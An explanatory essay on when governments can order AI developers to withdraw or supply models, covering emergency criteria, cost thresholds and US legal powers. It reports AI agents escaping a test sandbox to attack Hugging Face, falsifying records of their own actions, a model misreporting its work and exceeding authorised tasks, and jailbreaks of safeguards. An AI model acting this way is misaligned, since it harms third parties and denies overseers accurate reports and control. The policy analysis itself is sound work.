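# Government emergency orders to AI developers and the role of technical safety authorities

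## AI developers, their safety judgement and government direction

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and these frontier developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. In 2026 the US government began to overrule them. A June order took two of Anthropic's models offline, and the Pentagon had a dispute with the company over the terms for military use of its models. Such interventions raise the questions of who should give orders to a developer in a crisis, what evidence should be required, and what role the judgement of the engineers who built the system should play.

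Suppose that on a Friday evening officials come to believe, from an intelligence report and one demonstration, that a widely used model can help an attacker break into a power grid's controls. The developer's engineers watch the same demonstration but think the model adds little to what a competent attacker could already do, and that its safeguards catch most of that help. Either side could be wrong. Someone has to decide within hours whether to withdraw the model. Withdrawing it would cut off hospitals and businesses that have built it into their work, while leaving it up would give any attacker the weekend to use it.

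A *direction* is a binding government instruction to a developer about a particular system, such as an order to one company to cut off one model by midnight. A law that makes every developer publish a safety plan is a general rule, and an official who telephones a chief executive to ask for a delay is making a request, so neither is a direction. A direction to withdraw, restrict or slow a model is a *stop order*, as in June 2026. A *supply order* tells the developer to provide a model or service to the government, or to change one for government use, for example by delivering a version that no longer refuses to help plan military strikes. A stop order tends to override the engineers' view that a model is safe, while a supply order tends to override their view that it is not.

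### What a developer can switch off

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier developer usually keeps the weights to itself and runs them on servers it owns or rents. It also controls user accounts and the safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists several safeguards that the company uses against chemical and biological weapons. They include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions from those classifiers for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

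A model that runs this way is a hosted model, and its provider can withdraw access at any time. The provider can also tighten a classifier on one subject, suspend one class of users or disable one feature, so an order need not require full withdrawal. Shutdown can be very fast. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has built a "control room" that stops further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not need its own off switch. Taking down a product with millions of customers is messier, but in the Friday evening case the hours would be spent on the decision.

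An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. A stop order can require the developer to take down its download page and halt work on a successor. It cannot delete the copies already on other people's machines, and the holders of those copies can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An order to the developer therefore has its full effect only before publication. An order is limited in much the same way once a hosted model's weights are stolen. For this reason, Anthropic treats the security of weights as part of safety and recommends that developers protect the weights of models with more dangerous capabilities even against well-resourced attackers.

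A model can also do harm before its public release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has compiled the public record. Roughly 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack of more than 17,000 individual actions over a weekend. They stole credentials and copied private code. A stop order that covered only OpenAI's public products would not have stopped the attack.

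### How developers judge safety

A developer's *safety judgement* is its own technical assessment of what its system can do, how it may fail and which safeguards suffice. The nearest thing to a common description of how companies should form one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, sets out four layers:

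- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of all the others.

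In the first layer, developers base their safety judgement on tests and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding raised the safeguards required for release but did not stop the release. Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model had not quite met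 the bar. This was an engineering judgement about how much of a fault is tolerable, and another competent engineer could have set the bar elsewhere.

Published frameworks are meant to set risk thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines "High" and "Critical" thresholds. The company undertakes not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI rated Astra Critical before the framework contained any specific safeguards for that level, and had to devise them as it went. Some of these documents now have legal weight. OpenAI (2026) says its separate Frontier Governance Framework describes how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice, and a breach of that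 framework can bring penalties in California. Its critics consider it weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation.

Anthropic's policy shows that a safety judgement can also rest on a comparison with rivals. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It may therefore proceed while acknowledging that the absolute risk is high, because its own models add little to that risk. In the Friday evening case, an official and a developer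 could then agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about switching it off, because the official is asking how dangerous the model is and the developer is asking how much danger it adds.

Inside the companies, safety staff mostly advise the executives who make the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and reviews major contracts, so a supply order issued as a contract would also go to the officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it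 themselves when the comparison with competitors is a major part of the case for going ahead.

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. It can halt a release, and it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that arrangement when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. They also secured a rule that directors making safety decisions may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had also delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

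Developers' internal safety processes have a mixed record. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The people closest to a system can therefore misjudge it in ways that favour continuing the work.

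OpenAI did much better in September, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company had just been badly embarrassed. Outside review can take much longer. Anthropic, for example, allows its outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a report. A government that needs a technical opinion the same day will therefore get it from the developer's own monitoring staff.

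### What the Accord does not require

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it lacks legal force, penalties, a federal agency to supervise it, a certification process, technical standards for the audits and named auditors. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and no one can show that a company has broken a belief. The Accord uses "will" in its promise to hold regular meetings on standards. The published text also uses firmer wording when it says the companies are committed to the measures whether or not a law requires them, but it gives nobody the means to check that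 they comply.

Some accounts credit the Accord with more than its four layers contain. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm when something goes wrong. The layers provide only for an external auditor or evaluator. Embedded evaluators were under discussion that month, however. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for them and that OpenAI's Altman had agreed. Amodei had also called for slower development of new models, which the Accord also does not mention.

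This light arrangement has some merit, because developers know things about their systems that regulators do not, and detailed technical rules could be out of date within months. Critics say less about the gap that matters most in an emergency, which is that none of the four layers obliges a company to tell the government what its auditors found, or to do anything in particular when an official asks it to stop. Every reporting line ends at the company's own board. Agreement among the companies is an uncertain substitute for such obligations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, so a developer that wanted to slow down might even prefer a government order.

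### Safety authorities and civilian direction

In older industries, the maker of a dangerous product does not have the last word on its safety. Sanger observes that a drug company may not approve its own medicine. The Food and Drug Administration makes that decision. It is a *technical safety authority*, which is a person or body assigned to judge whether a system is safe, separately from those responsible for output, cost or politics. The US government's nearest equivalent for AI is CAISI, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department.

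The *standing* of such a body, meaning how much its judgement counts, depends on its legal basis, tenure, money, access to information, freedom to publish and right to decide. The standing of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is uneven. It has a basis in agreements with two states and a right to halt releases, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff for overseeing the company. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the sandbox failures that came before the Hugging Face attack. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit oversees, which leaves some doubt about how independent the committee is.

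Arguments about who should direct AI developers often depend on what "civilian" means. In military theory, civilian control means that elected leaders and their civilian appointees have the final word over the armed forces. In debates about AI policy, "civilian direction" can instead mean that a department such as Commerce, rather than the defence department, deals with the companies. A presidential order carried out by the Pentagon is civilian in the first sense but not the second. Pointing out that the defence secretary is a civilian therefore does not answer someone who objects to defence officials setting the terms for a commercial model.

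American practice mixes civilian and security agencies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Just Security explains that the order told the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, to devise classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities with the Treasury and two civilian technical agencies. Intelligence, defence and civilian officials likewise lead the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October. Departments can also disagree about a developer. Anthropic expanded an agreement with the General Services Administration, the civilian agency that buys for the rest of the government, while the company was on a Pentagon blacklist.

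## What makes a situation an emergency

A government that orders a developer to switch off a model by midnight skips the steps that normally protect the company and its customers, such as notice, a hearing and time to test the claim. Only an emergency justifies this. A situation is an *emergency* if serious harm is near, ordinary procedure is too slow to prevent it, and action now can reduce it. All three conditions must hold. If the model in the Friday evening case were open-weight and already on thousands of machines, the danger could be real and immediate, but an order to the developer would do almost nothing to reduce it, and officials would do better to warn grid operators.

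Scholars of emergency powers usually add surprise to the definition. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, describes emergencies as sudden, unexpected crises that require immediate action. Canaparo and Larkin (2023), in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, use a dictionary definition that also refers to unforeseen circumstances. They argue that a legislature can prepare for what it sees coming, so nobody can sensibly call the end of a fiscal year an emergency. A government may deserve blame for failing to prepare, but that is a poor reason to stop it from acting once the harm is close. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would still be an emergency even though people have been predicting one for years. Foresight matters mainly to the second condition, because officials who have long known about a danger will struggle to show that ordinary procedure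 was too slow if they never tried it.

Whether a response is too slow depends on the harm. Canaparo and Larkin point out that Congress declared war on Japan one day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, so even legislation can be quick. But several hundred AI agents working in parallel can do a lot in a day.

### Slow risks, embarrassments and wars

Some grave dangers develop slowly. In 2025 President Trump declared trade imbalances a national emergency and used the declaration to impose tariffs on nearly every country. Whatever harm the imbalances do, they had existed for decades, which gave Congress plenty of time to deal with them. Much of the worry about AI also concerns slow harms. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* quotes a letter in which 19 members of Congress warned that AI could displace millions of workers. That might do more damage than a cyberattack,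 but it would happen over years, and the remedy is legislation.

Officials can feel much more urgency about a political embarrassment than about a slow risk. Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused him the money. As Goitein recounts, unlawful crossings were then near a 40-year low, and Trump himself said "I didn't need to do this". President Biden took a similar approach in 2022 to forgive student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan. Both presidents' main difficulty was that Congress would not pass what they wanted. With AI, the equivalent might be a chatbot that mocks a cabinet secretary, or a leaked memo showing that an agency ignored a warning. Either would create pressure to act quickly, even though the only immediate harm would be to someone's reputation.

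A war may contain many emergencies, but it can also last for years, and most decisions in it can wait for a contract or a vote. Even in wartime, a defence department has no emergency when it wants a model for next year's logistics planning, but it does if a supplier cuts off software that its air defences need that night. Calling a situation a war also matters because war gives governments additional powers. Goitein criticises the administration for describing a Venezuelan gang's presence as an invasion to use a 1798 wartime deportation law.

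### A reported flaw with no known victim

Before the June order against Anthropic, the situation was roughly that researchers had reported a jailbreak that made a model help with hacking, and nobody knew of any attacker who had used it. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, recounts that researchers at Amazon had got past one model's safeguards and made it produce code for attacking software. The summary adds that Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models could do the same.

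A flaw can be an emergency even when no victim is known, since a careful attacker leaves few traces and the first known victim may be a large one. Whether harm is near depends on what the flaw gives attackers that they could not get elsewhere, which an engineer can test by giving other models the same task. Whether ordinary procedure is too slow depends on how long that test takes. Officials can usually wait an afternoon for the result, but if it will take a week, they have to decide while the report is still unverified. The third condition is easy to meet when the provider hosts the model. A reported flaw is therefore a possible emergency, and officials should act according to how likely the report is to be true.

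According to Spencer Fane, five senators asked the administration on 3 August 2026 how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from capabilities that create unacceptable risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well several OpenAI models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off so that the test would show their full ability. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment. They were trying to do better on the test, and an independent assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supplies most of the dates:

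- **Late May:** a team inside OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was.
- **9 to 13 July:** the agents attacked Hugging Face, whose own security team detected and stopped them.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack, still unaware that the agents were OpenAI's.
- **19 July:** a security alert at OpenAI led staff to start shutting down the test.
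- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and contacted Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI made its role public.

The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems days earlier. Between then and the alert, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

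The damage was limited. The agents took material from Hugging Face and entered accounts on four other services, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents could have done far more damage, because they had also gained control of parts of a platform that much of the AI industry depends on.

How much OpenAI knew beforehand is in dispute. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley accused the company of knowing about the agents' rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue. METR's assessment does not resolve this, because it mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. It also found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, though on a small scale, so an official who demands a developer's logs in an emergency may need someone to check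 them.

The government learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) reports had gone to the FBI before OpenAI made contact. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI had no federal duty to report. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, add that the incident probably fell below state reporting thresholds, so the public knows about it only because the companies chose to disclose it.

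Most of the public response came from Congress. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes a bill from one Democrat and one Republican to make developers build "kill switches", and another Republican's call for more resources for CAISI. Meanwhile, the administration continued work on its voluntary testing framework. Hawley opened his investigation in September. On the same day, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, in which a Claude model under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

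From 9 to 13 July the attack met all three conditions. Harm was under way, a hearing would have taken too long, and OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping the test. But nobody with the power to stop it knew what was happening. By the time the government could have addressed an order to OpenAI, the company had stopped the test runs. It then deactivated the main model involved. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also paused some of its training. A stop order on 21 July could usefully have made OpenAI prove that the model was off, but it could not have helped Hugging Face. Earlier reporting could have helped, because if OpenAI had been obliged to tell CAISI in late May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, officials could have raised the matter through ordinary procedure six weeks before the attack.

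The incident also shows why an emergency may call for a supply order. Hugging Face told investigators that safeguards on the leading commercial models had hampered its defence, and it used open-source models for part of the work. OpenAI gave it special access afterwards. If the attack had still been running, the most useful order might have been to give Hugging Face's security team a less restricted model.

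### Accelerating research without an incident

In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI systems do a growing share of its research, and each new model arrives sooner than the last. No model has escaped, no one has been hurt, and the company's safety staff report that their tests are keeping up, though with less time to spare.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's instructions and nobody can readily stop or correct it, would be a serious harm. It is much harder to tell from the rate of progress whether it is near, because fast research also produces better medicines and better safeguards. Governments still have some time to use ordinary procedures. Requiring reports, sending in evaluators and writing rules are the right measures while nobody can say when the danger would arrive. It is also unclear how much an order to one company would reduce the harm if its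 rivals are only a few months behind.

A situation becomes an emergency when a particular step is imminent and hard to reverse. For example, a developer might plan to start a training run on Monday in which the new model will work largely without human supervision, while evaluators need until Thursday to finish testing the current model. Or the developer might be about to publish the current model's weights. In either case, a short order to wait would preserve the option of not going ahead. Faster AI development makes such moments more common and leaves less time to argue about them, which is why some lawmakers want numerical triggers. But if a government declared an emergency because of the pace alone, it would have no obvious point at which to end it.

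### Acting before verification

The reported flaw is the case where officials most need to know how sure they have to be. To use invented figures, suppose that if the report is true, each day the model stays up carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $100 million a day. Shutting the model down prevents all of it but costs the model's users and its developer $50 million a day.

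Let *p* be the probability that the report is true. A shutdown prevents an expected 100*p* million dollars of harm a day and costs 50 million, so it pays only if *p* is above 50%. An official who thinks the report is equally likely to be true or false has no reason, on these figures, to prefer a shutdown to doing nothing.

A partial restriction, perhaps a tighter filter on hacking questions, might cost $5 million a day and remove 80% of the harm. It would then prevent an expected $80*p* million of harm a day, so it would be worth its cost when *p* is above 5/80, or 6.25%.

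Going from the restriction to a full shutdown removes the remaining 20% of the harm, worth 20*p* million dollars a day, but costs another $45 million a day. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the extra benefit is at most $20 million a day. A shutdown is therefore worse than the restriction here, even if the report is certainly true. Officials can use verification to decide whether to keep or lift the restriction, but no result would justify a shutdown.

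Other figures reverse this. Each row of the table changes one number and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | A full stop beats the partial restriction when the report is more than |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| An attack would do $100 billion of harm | 22.5% likely to be true |
| The restriction removes only 40% of the harm | 75% likely to be true |
| A shutdown costs only $15 million a day | 50% likely to be true |

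The Hugging Face incident had two of these features. OpenAI repaired the server its agents had been misusing, but the agents got around the repair almost at once, so partial measures were doing little to reduce the harm. The main model involved was also an internal prototype with no customers, so switching it off was much less disruptive than switching off a public product. Stopping the whole test was the right response, and based on the figures, it would have been justified even on fairly weak evidence.

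A partial restriction can also settle disagreements. Suppose the engineers put the chance that the report is true at 10% and the officials put it at 60%. If a shutdown is the only measure available, they will disagree about using it. If a good partial restriction is available, both should accept it, because even 10% is above the 6.25% threshold. This is a strong argument for building such restrictions in advance, since a filter that takes two weeks to write would come too late in an emergency.

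These calculations leave out a good deal. The 80% should be a net figure, because restricting a model's hacking skills also takes them away from defenders. Some harms, such as a large number of deaths, are hard to express in dollars. The 6.25% threshold is also low enough that restrictions could be worthwhile even if most of the reports behind them were false, provided that someone lifts each restriction promptly once its report proves wrong. A mistaken restriction left in place for a year costs about $1.8 billion without preventing any harm.

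### Powers that outlast the crisis

The American record gives little reason to expect emergencies to end promptly. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Thirty-four have formally ended, after a median of about 4.4 years. This median understates how long emergencies last because it excludes those still in force, including many of the longest. Presidents were still renewing 24 emergencies more than ten years after they were declared, and the oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. The emergency over malicious cyber activity began in April 2015, and Trump renewed it in March 2026.

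Most of these declarations support sanctions against foreign governments and people. Goitein notes that presidents have long treated the main sanctions law as a routine tool of foreign policy, so these declarations may be a poor guide to how long an order against an American company would last. The seven declarations that the Brennan Center lists as not involving that law are more varied. The one for Hurricane Katrina ended after eight weeks. The Covid-19 emergency lasted three years, until Congress ended it, and the one declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in force.

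Congress has tried before to keep emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Little recounts for the History Channel that a Senate committee discovered in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. A 1976 law ended them and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year. But a president can renew an emergency just by giving notice, while Congress can end one against the president's wishes only by passing a law, which the president may veto.

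Critics also object that the president alone judges whether there is an emergency, even though declaring one gives access to powers in 137 statutory provisions. Goitein, of the liberal Brennan Center, and Canaparo and Larkin, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, agree that vague triggers invite presidents to use a crisis, real or not, to get what Congress has refused them. Presidents' restraint hid this problem for decades. According to Goitein, the few declarations made outside sanctions law before 2019 all responded to sudden events. Lawfare found that Trump then issued roughly as many emergency orders of this kind in a single year as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. Justice Robert Jackson had written in 1952 that the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". AI developers have particular reason to worry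 about this, because almost any capable model could help somebody do something dangerous, so an official who wanted a pretext could easily find one.

The counterargument is that waiting for proof can also allow irreversible harm. Canaparo and Larkin accept that some events require action faster than Congress can provide it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew it had begun. An investigator on the independent assessment wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If that is right, a government that waits for a confirmed victim may act too late.

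This is a good argument for acting early, but not for vague or long-lasting orders. A mistaken order is reversible only if it actually ends. Congress wrote a much tighter emergency power in 1792, when it let the president call out the militia against an insurrection. The president first had to attempt a peaceful solution and get a judge to certify that local law enforcement could not cope, and the power expired after two years. George Washington met those conditions during the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794, so they did not make the power useless.

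Recent proposals also set time limits on emergencies. Canaparo and Larkin would limit any emergency that a president declares to two years. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced in August 2026, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Even 30 days is long for an order about a single model. If engineers can reproduce a reported flaw in three days, the order should lapse on the fourth day unless the government can show what they found.

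## The legal powers a government can use now

Even an order that lapses after four days needs a legal basis, and Congress has never created one for withdrawing an AI model. American officials who want to act now have to use laws about industrial production, technology exports and government purchasing. Those laws differ most in how far they let the government intervene in a company's business. The president has broad powers to demand information or forbid an act, narrower powers to require an act, and almost none to take over a company's operations.

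### Demanding information

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a Korean War law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, and it now includes protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and computer networks. Section 705, in Title VII of the Act, allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in order to administer the Act or study an industry. The Commerce Department exercises this power on the president's behalf. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

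President Biden appears to have relied on section 705 for part of an executive order in October 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to keep the government informed about how they trained and secured them, who held the weights, and what testers found when they tried to make the models misbehave. The Commerce Department had begun to require reports by the end of January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

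Lawyers disagree about whether the Act supports such a requirement. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the Act exists to get essential goods made and delivered, and that Biden used it to regulate speculative risks instead. The Institute for Law & AI memo calls the public arguments against the order weak but concedes that the requirement was unusual. Commerce normally surveys an industry once to find out what it can produce, and its last survey of AI was in 1994.

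A single emergency demand for information would be easier to defend than permanent reporting. If officials hear that a model can help attackers break into a power grid, critical infrastructure is plainly at stake, and they need the information only once. They would still have to connect the demand to an industry study or to something else the Act lets them do.

### Forbidding an act

Export law offers the government the quickest way to stop an activity. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department requires licences to export many "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Exports include sending items abroad and "deemed exports", in which a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so executives have a strong reason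 to comply before contesting an order.

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the process typically begins when the department finds that some activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It then informs the company, in an unpublished letter, that the activity now needs a licence. Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule.

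The June order against Anthropic probably rested on the same law, but it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. The order was reportedly prompted by concern about hacking, which is not the usual ground for these letters.

A company that receives a letter has little chance to contest the evidence. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts review whether an agency acted reasonably. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the power Congress gave them, but it cannot ask a judge to decide whether they gave too much weight to one unverified demonstration. When the case concerns a reported jailbreak, that may be the only question in dispute.

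Export rules are the law that works fastest on a hosted model, but they are of little use against an open-weight one. They generally do not cover software that a developer has released publicly without restrictions on passing it on, and the Institute for Law & AI memo concludes that officials cannot normally use them to restrict free and open-source software.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions law, covers a wider range of transactions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and may then block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The cyber emergency that presidents have renewed since 2015 might already meet the first requirement. IEEPA would work well against a foreign hacking group buying access to an American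 model, but less well for a flaw in the model itself when nobody has identified a foreign attacker.

IEEPA also has an exemption for informational materials, such as publications, films and news feeds. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the government from using the Act to regulate or prohibit their import or export, even indirectly. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A chatbot's answers are text, which favours applying the exemption, but a model also carries out tasks on request, and a working program for attacking a server has little in common with the materials listed. The exemption also excludes some material controlled under other export laws, so it might not protect a model that Commerce had validly put under licence.

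### Excluding a supplier

A supply-chain risk designation bars government contractors from using the designated company's products in their government work, but the company can still sell to everyone else. Congress wrote these powers to counter sabotage and espionage, but they also give officials leverage over a developer that refuses to supply a model on the government's terms.

Two statutes provide for such designations. One covers defence purchasing, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers agencies in general. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic in March 2026. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the defence purchasing designation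 in a California trial court, and the two courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports her finding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of its model after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

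The 2018 Act refers to a risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the supplier's motive does not matter. But almost every software company controls and updates its product, and AI developers build safeguards by deciding what their models will refuse. The ruling therefore allows the Pentagon to treat ordinary safety work as a supply-chain risk when that work interferes with what the Pentagon wants to do.

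The ruling may not last. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

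### Requiring an act

Title I of the DPA is the closest thing in American law to a general power to issue supply orders. An official attaches a priority rating to a contract, and the supplier must accept the contract and fill it before its unrated work. A contract rated "DX" also goes ahead of one rated "DO". Six federal agencies hold this power, and Commerce administers the system. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used it to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccines. Title I also includes an "allocations" power to direct materials, services and facilities wherever national defence requires, but no president has used it since the end of the Cold War.

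For AI, the priority system would work best for allocating computing capacity. If a developer ran short of servers during a cyberattack, officials could require it to serve the teams defending the power grid before its other customers.

An order to change the model is harder to justify. Commerce's rules allow a supplier to reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that it does not supply a model without safeguards, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. If the developer already makes a special version for agencies, the government could answer that it is only asking for a different specification. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but no court has ruled on these arguments.

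The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further requirement that the president find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the statute, this requirement applies to controls on the general distribution of a material. Advanced chips could meet it when supply is short. Model weights fit less easily, since a copy costs almost nothing and they are scarce only because their owner keeps them private.

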